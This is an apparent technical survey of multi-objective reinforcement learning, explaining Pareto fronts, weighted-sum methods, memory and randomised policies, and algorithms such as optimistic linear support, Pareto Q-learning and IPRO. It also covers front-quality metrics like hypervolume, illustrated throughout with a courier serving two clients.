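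Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* They also prove that the deterministic policies behind neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action they take in just one state, and they use this to search the front from corner to corner. They assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and a positive probability of starting in every state. The exceptions to the one-state difference form a set of measure zero among all possible transition probabilities and rewards, so they occur only when those values coincide exactly.

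Such coincidences are easy to construct by hand. Suppose a coin toss permanently assigns the courier to one of two towns. In each town, the courier serves one client every day, which earns that client a reward of 1 per day, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Serving Client 1 in both towns earns (10, 0), serving Client 2 in both earns (0, 10), and each mixed policy earns (5, 5). The attainable set is a line segment with only two corners, and their policies differ in both towns. If Client 1's reward in the second town is 1.1 instead of 1, serving Client 1 in both towns earns (10.5, 0), and serving Client 2 in the first town and Client 1 in the second earns (5.5, 5). That point lies outside the line from (10.5, 0) to (0, 10), so it becomes a third corner, and moving between neighbouring corners along the front changes the action in only one town.

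In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that the attainable set is also a polytope when the task has a fixed number of steps and a fixed starting state. In their setting, the action probabilities may depend on the step as well as the state.

### What weighted sums can find

The most common way to look for points on the front is to choose a weight $w_i \ge 0$ for each source, not all zero, and maximise

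$$\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

If a policy maximises a weighted sum of the returns and all the weights are strictly positive, it is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. This holds for any set of permitted policies.

If some weights are zero, a dominated policy can be among those that reach the maximum. In the slack courier problem, A and E tie at 10 when Client 2 has zero weight, even though E dominates A, so an algorithm that stops at the first maximum may return A. Qiu and colleagues show that all policies that reach the maximum are still *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is strictly better for every source.

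A point on the front is *supported* if it maximises some weighted sum of the returns. Lu and colleagues use convexity to prove that every point on the front is supported, though some of the weights may be zero. Qiu and colleagues use the flat sides of the polytope to prove the stronger result that strictly positive weights always exist. This stronger result can fail for a convex set with a curved boundary. For example, the point (1, 0) is on the front of the quarter disc bounded by the two axes and the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but it maximises a weighted sum only when the second source has zero weight.

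An algorithm won't necessarily find a point just because it is supported. In the four-route problem with chance, the algorithm returns A if Client 1 has even slightly more weight, and B if Client 2 does. With exactly equal weights, every point between A and B ties, so the algorithm may return any of them. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to a corner, and the few that don't are impossible to hit reliably in practice.

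One proposal is to add a bonus for randomness to every reward, such as the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus rounds off the Pareto front, so that each set of positive weights leads to a single point and a small change in the weights moves that point only slightly. For a courier who chooses between A and B with weights 0.6 and 0.4, an entropy bonus with coefficient 1 changes the best policy from "always A" to "A with probability 0.88". However, the agent now solves a slightly different problem, and a larger bonus makes the difference greater.

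If the designer forbids randomised policies, some points on the Pareto front may be *unsupported*, meaning that no choice of weights gives them the highest weighted score. Route C is an example. When the weights add up to 1, C always scores 4, while the better of A and B always scores at least 5.

Qiu and colleagues give a similar example with four actions:

| Action | First reward | Second reward | On the front without chance? | Do any weights select it? |
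|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no, action 4 dominates it | no |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.3 | yes | no |

Let the first reward have weight $\lambda$ and the second $1-\lambda$. Action 4 then scores $0.3 + 0.35\lambda$. It matches action 2 only if $\lambda$ is at least about 0.57, and it matches action 1 only if $\lambda$ is at most about 0.46, so it never wins. (The paper's text names action 3 as the Pareto-optimal action that the weights miss. This is a slip, since its own numbers show that action 4 dominates action 3.)

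Action 4 loses because taking action 1 with probability 0.3 and action 2 otherwise earns (0.65, 0.35) on average, which dominates it. In any finite set of policies, some lottery over the other policies dominates each unsupported point on the front. A designer can therefore ignore the unsupported points if random choices are allowed, but otherwise needs a method other than weighted sums to find them.

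### Memory in place of chance

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) mentions two practical reasons to forbid random choices: random behaviour is hard to reproduce and therefore to debug, and a manufacturer wants all its products to have the same design. If the agent makes many decisions, it can use memory to achieve some of what random choices would.

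Suppose the courier chooses every day between a reward of (1, 0) and a reward of (0, 1), with $\gamma = 0.9$. There is only one state, so a deterministic policy without memory must make the same choice every day and earns (10, 0) or (0, 10). A courier who remembers yesterday's choice can alternate. Starting with Client 1, this earns

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-0.81},\ \frac{0.9}{1-0.81}\right) \approx (5.26,\ 4.74)$$

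Client 1 gets more because the first day counts most. A policy with longer memory can get closer to an even split. For example, if Client 1 gets the first six days and the twelfth, and Client 2 gets the rest, the returns are about (4.9994, 5.0006).

For every split of the 10, some fixed schedule reaches it exactly. The schedule gives Client 1 each day whose value still fits within Client 1's planned return, and gives Client 2 the other days. This works whenever all later days together are worth at least as much as today, which is true if $\gamma \ge 0.5$. A more impatient agent can't reach every split. With $\gamma = 0.4$, today is worth 1 and all later days together are worth only 0.67, so the client served first always ends up ahead.

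Policies with memory can also dominate policies that would otherwise be on the Pareto front. In White's 1982 example, the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing the third action gives a discounted return of (10, 10), but alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2).

| Permitted policies | Front for one trip, routes A–D | Front for a daily choice of (1, 0) or (0, 1), $\gamma = 0.9$ |
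|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no memory | (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) | (10, 0), (0, 10) |
| Deterministic, with memory | (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) | the whole line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) |
| Stochastic, with or without memory | the whole line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) | the whole line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) |

Memory doesn't help on a single trip, because the courier makes only one decision.

Some goals require memory even when policies may choose actions at random. Delgrange and colleagues study agents that should reach each of several sets of states at least once. Visiting a set a second time is worth nothing, but the current state may not show whether the agent has already been there. In their example with two sets, deterministic policies without memory reach them with probabilities (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.7, 0.7). A deterministic policy that acts differently the second time it visits a certain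 state achieves (1, 0.8), which dominates both (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7). Recording in the state which sets the agent has already reached restores the usual theory, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the number of sets.

### How much chance is enough

Suppose an agent tosses a fresh coin at every step of an endless task. Copying its behaviour exactly by picking a deterministic policy at the start would require a random choice among uncountably many policies. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) shows that, with $n$ reward sources, a random choice among at most $n+1$ deterministic policies is enough to match the agent's expected returns, though these policies may need memory.

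Their theorem holds for any way of scoring a run, not just discounted rewards, provided that every policy has finite expected scores. If some expectations are infinite but still well defined, a lottery over $n+1$ policies can come as close as one likes to any attainable combination of expected scores. With general scores, the attainable set is still convex when the expectations are finite, but it may not be a polytope.

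Main and Randour illustrate the use of lotteries with a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 on average. No deterministic policy achieves both goals, even with memory. The commuter can achieve both with a lottery between two deterministic policies, which are to always wait for the train or to try the train twice and then cycle.

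A lottery over at most $n$ policies can reach any point on the front of a polytope, because each such point lies on a flat side with at most $n-1$ dimensions. With two clients, the lottery therefore needs at most two policies.

This changes if the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose the courier comes to two junctions that look the same and, at the second, can't remember the first. Turning left at both earns 10 for Client 1, turning right at both earns 10 for Client 2, and one turn each way earns nothing. A courier who turns left with probability $p$ at each junction earns $(10p^2,\ 10(1-p)^2)$ on average, so tossing a fair coin at each earns only (2.5, 2.5). The attainable returns form a curve that bends inwards and doesn't include (5, 5).

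If the courier can remember the first turn, one coin toss is enough, because it can repeat that turn at the second junction. More generally, suppose an agent remembers everything it has seen and done, the task ends after a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many actions and observations. Then there are finitely many deterministic plans, and every random policy is equivalent to a lottery over them. The attainable set is again a polytope, and a lottery over at most $n+1$ plans reaches any point in it. Convexity can therefore fail when partial observation is combined with a lack of memory, but not because of partial observation alone.

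### The cost of forbidding chance

If policies may be randomised, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether some policy meets the targets for all sources' discounted returns at once. The constraints are the equations for the occupancy measure and the requirement that each source's return be at least its target. A similar method works for targets on the probabilities of reaching certain states.

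Delgrange and colleagues show that the question becomes NP-complete if the agent can use neither randomness nor memory, even with two objectives. No known method is fast on all large cases, and such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other hard problems.

The proof turns a problem about adding numbers into a decision process. Take the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9, which add up to 25. A dispatcher sends the courier to one of four stops with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25, and at each stop the courier can serve only one of two clients. Suppose the goal is to serve Client 1 with probability 12/25 and Client 2 with probability 13/25. If the courier always makes the same choice at a given stop, reaching this goal requires finding some of the numbers that add up to exactly 12. Here 3 and 9 do, but with hundreds of large numbers the search can be infeasible. A courier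 who can choose at random avoids the search by serving Client 1 with probability 12/25 at every stop.

Trying every policy is infeasible. The problems in Delgrange and colleagues' experiments often had more than $10^{10{,}000}$ deterministic policies without memory.

Some multi-objective problems remain hard even when policies can be randomised. When the goals are to reach sets of states, the general problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of objectives is fixed, but it is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, if that number can grow.

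### Best from the start and best from every state

A single policy can be optimal from every starting state when there is only one reward. With several rewards, a policy may be dominated from each starting state considered separately, even if no other policy dominates it when the returns from all the states are compared together.

Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, which we can picture as the north and south of a city where a courier works. Each day, a fair coin toss determines where the courier works next, whatever the courier does. In the north, the two actions earn rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1). In the south, they earn (10, 1) and (5, 2). The discount factor is 0.5. The first policy below chooses at random in both places. The second policy takes the first action 60% of the time in the north and always in the south.

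| Policy | Returns from the north | Returns from the south |
|---|---|---|
| Either action with equal probability | (8.25, 5.25) | (12.75, 3.75) |
| First action 60% in the north, 100% in the south | (8.9, 5.6) | (16.3, 3.2) |

The second policy dominates the first when the courier starts in the north, but is worse for Client 2 when the courier starts in the south. Other policies dominate the first from the south, but no other policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well for both clients from both places. The first policy is therefore Pareto-optimal if an improvement is required from every state, but it can be improved on if the courier's starting place is known.

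Lu and colleagues prove that if the process is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state, the same policies are Pareto-optimal for any starting state or distribution over starting states. These policies are also Pareto-optimal when returns from every state are compared at once, but the converse isn't always true. The difference between the two definitions disappears as the discount factor approaches 1, because the starting state then matters less and less. In the city example, some policies already beat the random one from both places at a discount factor of 0.9.

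This complicates dynamic programming, which builds up the returns of each state from those of the next. For a single reward, the Bellman equation does this with one number per state. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, show what can go wrong if one simply replaces the number with a set of vectors. Suppose that in both parts of the city the courier can earn (1, 0) or (0, 1) each day, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The vector (10, 0) is attainable from the north and (0, 10) from the south. But the first requires serving Client 1 everywhere and the second requires serving Client 2 everywhere, so no single policy without memory achieves both. (A courier who remembers the starting place can.)

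Feinstein and colleagues therefore work with a set of functions, $\mathbb{V}^*$. Each function $V$ in it belongs to one policy and gives that policy's return vector from every state. The policies may use chance and may change from step to step, but cannot remember earlier states. The paper minimises costs, but its equation has the same form for rewards:

$$\mathbb{V}^* = \Big\{\, s \mapsto \sum_a \delta(a \mid s)\Big[\mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big] \;:\; \delta \in \mathcal{D},\ V \in \mathbb{V}^* \Big\}$$

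Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all rules for choosing the first action. Combining any rule for the first step with any attainable function for the remaining steps gives an attainable function, and every attainable function can be formed this way. The equation describes all attainable returns, good and bad, so it doesn't maximise anything on the right-hand side. Removing the dominated returns afterwards gives the Pareto front.

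Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution, this equation has several, including the empty set. $\mathbb{V}^*$ is the largest solution whose functions stay within the bounds that the rewards impose. We can show this by applying the equation repeatedly to any function in such a solution. Each application gives the rule for one more step and multiplies the remainder by another factor of $\gamma$. In the limit, the remainder vanishes, and the sequence of rules is a policy with exactly the returns that the function gives.

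A simpler version applies to an agent with one known starting state. Feinstein and colleagues show that the sets of vectors attainable from each state separately also satisfy a recursion, in which the vector for each possible next state may come from a different policy. A 2006 theorem by Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Thomas Henzinger implies that, from a given start, some random policy earns the same returns without remembering which state came second, as such a plan seems to require.

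## Computing the Pareto front and checking it

A designer who knows the shape of the front still has to find the policies on it. If the problem is small and its model is known, several methods find them exactly. In a larger problem, an agent has to learn them by trial and error. The computed front is then an estimate, which can leave out good policies or include returns that no policy achieves.

Most methods search for the Pareto front by solving a series of single-reward problems, because good solvers for those already exist. The parts of the front a method can miss depend mainly on how it chooses those problems.

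### Choosing the weights

The simplest method is a weight sweep. The designer picks several sets of weights, trains one agent per set on the weighted sum of the rewards, and keeps the results that no other result dominates.

Suppose we add a route F, which gives each client 6, to the courier's routes A to D. Let $w$ be Client 1's weight and $1-w$ Client 2's. A sweep over ten evenly spaced values of $w$ from 0 to 1 returns B four times, F twice and A four times, so ten runs find only three policies. A sweep can also miss policies. If F gave each client only 5.1, it would have the highest score only for $w$ between 0.49 and 0.51, and this sweep would miss it because the nearest weights it tries are 0.44 and 0.56.

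A finer sweep would fix that, but no sweep finds an unsupported point such as route C. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) ran a ten-weight sweep on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The front contains ten policies, but after about 200 iterations the sweep returned only the two at the ends, which reach a treasure worth 1 after one step and a treasure worth 124 after 19 steps.

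*Optimistic linear support* chooses each new weight by looking at the policies found so far. If $S$ is the set of their return vectors, the best known score at weight $w$ is

$$V_S(w) = \max_{\mathbf{v} \in S} \big[w\,v_1 + (1-w)\,v_2\big]$$

The graph of this function consists of straight pieces that meet at the weights where two known policies tie. Any new policy's score is also a straight line in $w$, so if that line lies above a piece anywhere, it must lie above at least one of the piece's ends. The algorithm therefore only needs to test the ends of the range and the weights where known policies tie.

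For routes A to D, the extreme weights find A and B, which tie at $w = 0.5$. There A and B both score 5 and C scores 4, so the solver finds no improvement and the algorithm stops. With F available, it goes on for longer:

| Step | Client 1's weight | Best known score | Best score the solver finds | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none yet | 10 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | B |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | F |
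| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 | none |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 | none |

Steps 4 and 5 test the weights at which F ties with A and with B. The procedure would also find the weaker version of F at its third step, because that step tests a weight of exactly 0.5.

The method is "optimistic" because it first tests the weight where the most improvement is still possible. After step 2, we know that neither client can get more than 10, so some policy might score 10 at equal weights, which is 5 more than A or B. Step 3 shows that no policy's returns add up to more than 12, so the best remaining possibility at $w = 0.6$ is (10, 2), which scores 6.8. A designer who can accept a weighted score up to 0.8 below the best could stop after three steps.

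If the solver is exact, the algorithm finds every corner of the front. With two rewards and random choices allowed, the rest of the front is the straight lines between neighbouring corners. Li and colleagues show that finding the rest is harder with three or more rewards. A corner and one of its edges can be on the front even though all the flat sides that meet there contain dominated points. A list of corners therefore doesn't show which of the points between them are on the front.

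### Walking from corner to corner

Li and colleagues' own algorithm finds the edges and flat sides as well. It uses the fact that neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. The steps are:

1. Choose any positive weights and solve the problem once, which gives a first corner.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in one state, and discard those that another of these neighbours dominates.
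3. Compute the convex hull of the current point and the remaining neighbours, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Keep the sides that touch the current point.
4. Check which of these sides, and which of their edges, are on the front. Add their corners to a queue.
5. Repeat from step 2 for each corner in the queue until none is left.

The check in step 4 uses the outward normal vector of each flat side of the hull. A side is on the front exactly when every entry of its normal vector is positive. An edge or other smaller face is on the front if some non-negative combination of the normals of the sides that meet there has only positive entries. A linear program can find such a combination.

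If the courier starts at A with F available, one of the two edges at A leads to F and has the normal (6, 4), so it is on the front. Scaled to sum to 1, this normal gives the weights that optimistic linear support tested in step 4. The other edge leads straight to B and has the normal (−1, −1), so the walk does not follow it and instead goes from A to F, then from F to B. It never reaches C, because F dominates C and the walk only visits points on the front.

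To reach a point between two neighbouring corners of the Pareto front, the agent can choose at random between the two corner policies' actions in the one state where the policies differ.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions in each, a corner has $S(A-1)$ neighbours to evaluate. For 8 states and 7 actions, that is 48 neighbours, out of 5,764,801 deterministic policies. Evaluating a given policy takes much less computation than finding the best one, which optimistic linear support has to do at every step. Optimistic linear support also compares each new weight with the earlier ones, and the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the number of corners.

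In Li and colleagues' tests, the walk recovered the whole front of every problem with three rewards, and its running time grew much more slowly than that of optimistic linear support in problems with four rewards. But these problems had only 5 or 8 states, and the algorithm was given the model. If an agent had to estimate the returns from experience, errors could make the walk follow the wrong edges. Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

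### Storing sets of return vectors

Pareto Q-learning, which Van Moffaert and Nowé introduced in 2014, uses no weights at all. It extends Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With several rewards there may be no single best next action, so Pareto Q-learning keeps a set of vectors for each action:

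$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \big\{\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in \mathrm{ND}(s')\,\big\}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{r}}(s,a)$ is the average reward so far, $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathrm{ND}(s')$ contains the non-dominated vectors among those stored for the actions in $s'$. This adapts White's 1982 dynamic programming to an agent that doesn't know the model.

Sets of vectors are harder to update than single numbers. The agent can move a single old estimate towards a new one, but with sets it isn't clear which old vector should move towards which new one, and vectors appear and disappear during learning. Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid this problem by storing the average reward and the set of future vectors separately, and adding them only when the agent needs the total.

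Separate storage also lets the agent follow a chosen vector to the end. In one of the paper's examples, the first action earns (0.2, 0) and leads to a state with three actions, which earn (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). With no discounting, the start state has three undominated vectors: (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). An agent that aims for (2.2, 0.4) takes the first action, subtracts (0.2, 0), and looks for an action worth (2.0, 0.4). Without such a target, an agent could switch between trade-offs along the way and end up with a dominated policy, even if it picked an undominated action in each state.

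Pareto Q-learning can find unsupported points, and on Deep Sea Treasure it found all ten Pareto-optimal policies. At first it learned more slowly than the weight sweep, because weights direct each run towards a particular part of the front. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that the method converges but give no formal proof, and they restrict it to tasks that end.

The sets can become impractically large. If an action leads at random to one of two states with ten stored vectors each, the agent has to consider up to 100 combinations, and this multiplication repeats at every earlier step.

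### Asking for a minimum from every source

A designer can also look for unsupported points by setting a minimum return for each source. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). IPRO repeatedly runs a solver to find a policy whose return from every source is above that source's minimum. If the solver finds a Pareto-optimal policy, IPRO can rule out every combination of returns that the policy dominates and every combination that would beat it for all sources. If no policy exceeds all the minimums, IPRO can rule out every combination above them.

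For routes A to D, IPRO first maximises each client's return, which gives A, B and the ideal point (10, 10). It then searches as follows:

| Search for a policy that gives more than | Result | Upper limits on undiscovered points | Largest possible distance to a known point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any search) | A and B known | (10, 10) | 10 |
| (0, 0) | C | (4, 10) and (10, 4) | 4 |
| (4, 0) | none | (4, 10) | 4 |
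| (0, 4) | none | none left | 0 |

The last column is IPRO's main advantage over the other methods. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of upper limits and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of return vectors found so far, every undiscovered point on the front is within

$$\max_{\mathbf{u} \in \mathcal{U}}\, \min_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{V}}\, \max_i |u_i - v_i|$$

of some known point, where the distance is the largest difference for any one source. The designer can stop as soon as this falls below a chosen tolerance $\tau$.

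One way to do each search is to maximise the sum of the returns subject to $J_i(\pi) \ge r_i + \tau$ for every source $i$, where $r_i$ is the minimum return for that source and $\tau$ is a margin above it. The solution is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would also meet the constraints and have a higher sum. With a known model, the search is fast if policies can choose actions at random, but may take too long to be practical if they must be deterministic.

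For large problems, Röpke and colleagues replaced the exact solver with neural networks and compared IPRO with three earlier methods. They ran each method five times and measured the largest distance from any point on the front to the nearest point that the method had found. (They didn't know the true fronts, so they used the best points from all the methods and runs together.)

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 rewards | Minecart, 3 rewards | Reacher, 4 rewards |
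|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

A2C and DQN, like PPO, are standard training methods. GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning use weighted sums, so they did badly on Deep Sea Treasure and best on Minecart, which its designers built to have no unsupported points. IPRO did reasonably well on all three tasks, except when it used DQN. It generally needed more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time, while they learn many at once.

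### How large fronts can grow

If the designer forbids random choices, the number of points on the front can double with every extra decision. Suppose the courier serves one of two clients each day, and the days are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to whichever client gets them. Every schedule splits the same total differently, so none dominates another. Ten days give 1,024 points on the front, and thirty give more than a billion. But all these points lie on one straight line, so if the courier can choose at random, it can match any of them on average by randomising between two policies, each of which always serves the same client.

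A designer can also keep the number down by accepting a tolerance. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO needs at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} k_j - \prod_{j=1}^{n} (k_j - 1)$$

searches, where $k_j$ is the range of source $j$'s returns divided by the tolerance, rounded up. If every $k_j$ is 10, the limit is 19 searches for two sources, 271 for three, 3,439 for four and 468,559 for six. A finer tolerance raises the limit only polynomially, but each extra source multiplies it roughly tenfold.

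The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that covering $n$ objectives with 100 points per objective takes $100^n$ samples.

### One network for many policies

Training a separate network for every point on the front takes a lot of computation, and neighbouring policies often have much in common. A *weight-conditioned* network takes the weights as an extra input alongside the state, so it represents a family of policies $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$. During training, the designer repeatedly draws new weights and trains the network to do well on each. Afterwards, a user can switch to another trade-off by changing the input weights, with no further training.

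The agent records each reward separately, so it can reuse a single experience for many reward weights. For example, it can use a slow drive that saved fuel to learn what to do when fuel matters and what to avoid when speed matters.

Researchers introduced Q-networks of this kind, including envelope Q-learning, in 2019. PD-MORL extended the approach to continuous control in 2023 and has since served as a baseline for newer methods.

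In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that one set of parameters is too restrictive when different trade-offs require very different behaviour. They use a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the parameters of another network. It takes the reward weights as input and generates the parameters of a policy network for them. They then blend these parameters with a shared set to keep training stable.

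The paper compares this method with seven others on five simulated robot tasks, using hypervolume, a measure of a front's quality (higher is better). The method's average rank was 1.8, against 2.7 for PD-MORL, the runner-up. Most of its lead in absolute terms came from one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, where it scored 8.63 million and PD-MORL scored 7.48 million. It was slightly behind PD-MORL on Walker2d (5.36 against 5.41 million) and behind three of the older methods on Hopper. Without the blending, its score on Ant fell to 1.39 million. The scores are averages over six runs, and the paper gives no spread, so the small differences may be noise.

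The hypernetwork still trains on weighted sums, which causes a problem for any weight-conditioned network. In the courier problem with F, the best policy is B up to $w = 0.4$, then F up to 0.6, then A. The network has to learn sudden jumps between these policies, and the weighted-sum objective doesn't push it to learn the mixtures in between.

Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point. In the four-route problem with random choices, minimising the larger of $w(10 - J_1)$ and $(1-w)(10 - J_2)$ gives returns of $(10w,\ 10(1-w))$. Equal weights give (5, 5), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give (6, 4), and changing the weights gradually moves the courier along the whole front. Kubo and colleagues prove that, for finite problems with random choices, their smooth version gives exactly one Pareto-optimal return vector for each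 set of positive weights, and that this vector changes continuously with the weights as long as no weight comes too close to zero. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

On eight tasks with discrete actions and eight runs each, Kubo and colleagues' method had an average hypervolume rank of 1.75 among six methods. A network trained on weighted sums ranked 4.25, and C-MORL, a 2025 method that doesn't rely on a single weight-conditioned network, ranked 4.12. The new method had almost no lead on the average score over many weights, where it ranked 3.12 and the closest baseline 3.38, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. On eight robot tasks with continuous actions, a simplified version tied for first place on hypervolume among the methods that learn without a model of the environment.

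A designer may already have agents that each do one thing well, such as running fast or saving energy. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, build a front from such specialists. Their method finds a large gap between two known points and calculates weights that aim for the middle of it. It then mixes the specialists' recorded experience in those proportions, and trains a new policy to imitate the actions that score well under those weights. (*PA2D-MORL* also fills gaps, but by further training the policies on either side of them.)

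Thakar and colleagues report fronts comparable to those of established methods on five robot tasks, starting from the same specialists. In the abstract, they say their method used 0.001% of the baselines' samples, which would be a factor of 100,000, but in the introduction they say other methods used up to 1,000 times as many. Either saving is large, but neither figure includes training the specialists.

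Yang and colleagues train one policy on recorded runs from several robot tasks. A user can specify the trade-off in numbers or in words such as "run economically". They report better results than earlier methods on most tasks of D4MORL, a benchmark of recorded robot data, and say that the policy adapts to a new task from a few examples. Part of the training uses only the runs with the best trade-offs in the data. They point out that these runs may not be Pareto-optimal, because the data may not include runs from a better policy.

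### Measuring the quality of a front

To compare two computed fronts, researchers usually reduce each to a number. The most common choice is *hypervolume*. The designer picks a reference point $\mathbf{r}$ that is worse than any acceptable outcome, and measures the region between it and the front:

$$\mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{V}; \mathbf{r}) = \mathrm{vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{V}} [\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

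Here $[\mathbf{r}, \mathbf{v}]$ is the box with opposite corners at $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$. With two rewards, the boxes are rectangles and the hypervolume is an area.

For the courier's routes A, B and C with reference point (0, 0), C's rectangle is 4 by 4 and has area 16. A's and B's rectangles each have zero width or zero height, so they add nothing to the total of 16. If the reference point is (−1, −1), C's rectangle has area 25, and A's and B's each have area 11, of which 5 lies inside C's. The total is 25 + 6 + 6 = 37. Removing either A or B would lower it by 6, and removing C would lower it by 16.

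It is easy to count overlaps twice. The two policies that the weight sweep found on Deep Sea Treasure cover rectangles of area 24 and 744, measured from Van Moffaert and Nowé's reference point. These rectangles overlap by 6, so the hypervolume is 762. Their paper reports 768, which includes the overlap twice.

Van Moffaert and Nowé describe hypervolume as the only measure known to increase strictly with Pareto dominance. This property requires a reference point that is strictly worse than every point on the front. A and B add nothing from (0, 0) because it doesn't meet that requirement. Changing the units of one reward doesn't affect which front has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is converted too, because every hypervolume is multiplied by the same factor. Moving the reference point can change which front scores higher. From (−1, −1), C alone scores 25 and A and B together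 score 21. From (−10, −10), C alone scores 196 and A and B together score 300, because a distant reference point favours the ends of the front.

Another common measure is *expected utility*, the average over many weights of the best weighted score in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{V}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v} \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}\Big]$$

If all weights are equally likely, A and B together have an expected utility of 7.5. Adding F raises this to 7.6, but adding C doesn't change it, because C never has the highest score. C nevertheless accounts for all the hypervolume measured from (0, 0).

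*Sparsity* measures how far apart neighbouring points are. For each reward, one sorts the points by their return and adds up the squared gaps between neighbours, then divides the total over all rewards by the number of points minus one. A lower value is meant to be better.

| Computed front | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Expected utility | Sparsity | Largest distance to a missed point |
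|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 21 | 7.5 | 200 | 6 |
| C | 16 | 25 | 4 | undefined | 6 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 37 | 7.5 | 52 | 0 |

Sparsity is a poor measure on its own. A set containing only (4, 4) and (4.1, 3.9) has a sparsity of 0.02, far better than 52, but covers almost none of the front.

The right measure depends on how people will use the front. If they will choose by weighted sums, expected utility is suitable, as long as the weights it averages over are similar to theirs. If the agent can choose between policies at random, hypervolume can be misleading. Measured from (0, 0), A and B alone have a hypervolume of 0, but the points the agent can reach by choosing between them with a biased coin cover an area of 50. Filling in the points between two corners increases the hypervolume but doesn't raise the best weighted score for any weights, which may help explain why Kubo and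 colleagues' method did much better on hypervolume than on expected utility.

Röpke and colleagues suggest measuring the worst case when nobody knows how people will choose. They generate many scoring functions whose scores never fall when a return rises, and report the largest loss in score under any of them from using the computed front instead of the true one. Unlike expected utility with weighted sums, this measure can penalise a front that leaves out C.

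### How a computed front goes wrong

If the designer has forbidden random choices, a method based on weighted sums may miss unsupported points. The typical sign is that trying more weights keeps producing the same few policies, with wide gaps between their returns. A search that sets minimum returns can check a gap directly. For the courier, requiring a return above 0 for both clients is enough to find C.

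But the result of such a search depends on the solver. Suppose a neural network fails to find C on IPRO's first search. IPRO then rules out everything above (0, 0), which leaves A and B as the only possible points on the front. It stops and reports a maximum error of 0, when the true error is 6. Röpke and colleagues added a procedure that corrects earlier failures when a later policy contradicts them, but here there are no later searches. Before trusting the bound, it would be sensible to repeat the failed search with a different starting seed or a longer training run.

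Random variation can also make a front look too good. If evaluation noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 20 evaluations of the same policy is on average about 1.9 too high. A front that keeps every undominated result tends to keep these lucky results. Röpke and colleagues let all the methods in their comparison accumulate points throughout training. This is fair between methods, but it means that a lucky result on a random task like Minecart never drops out. The remedy is to run the final policies again on new episodes and recompute the front from those results.

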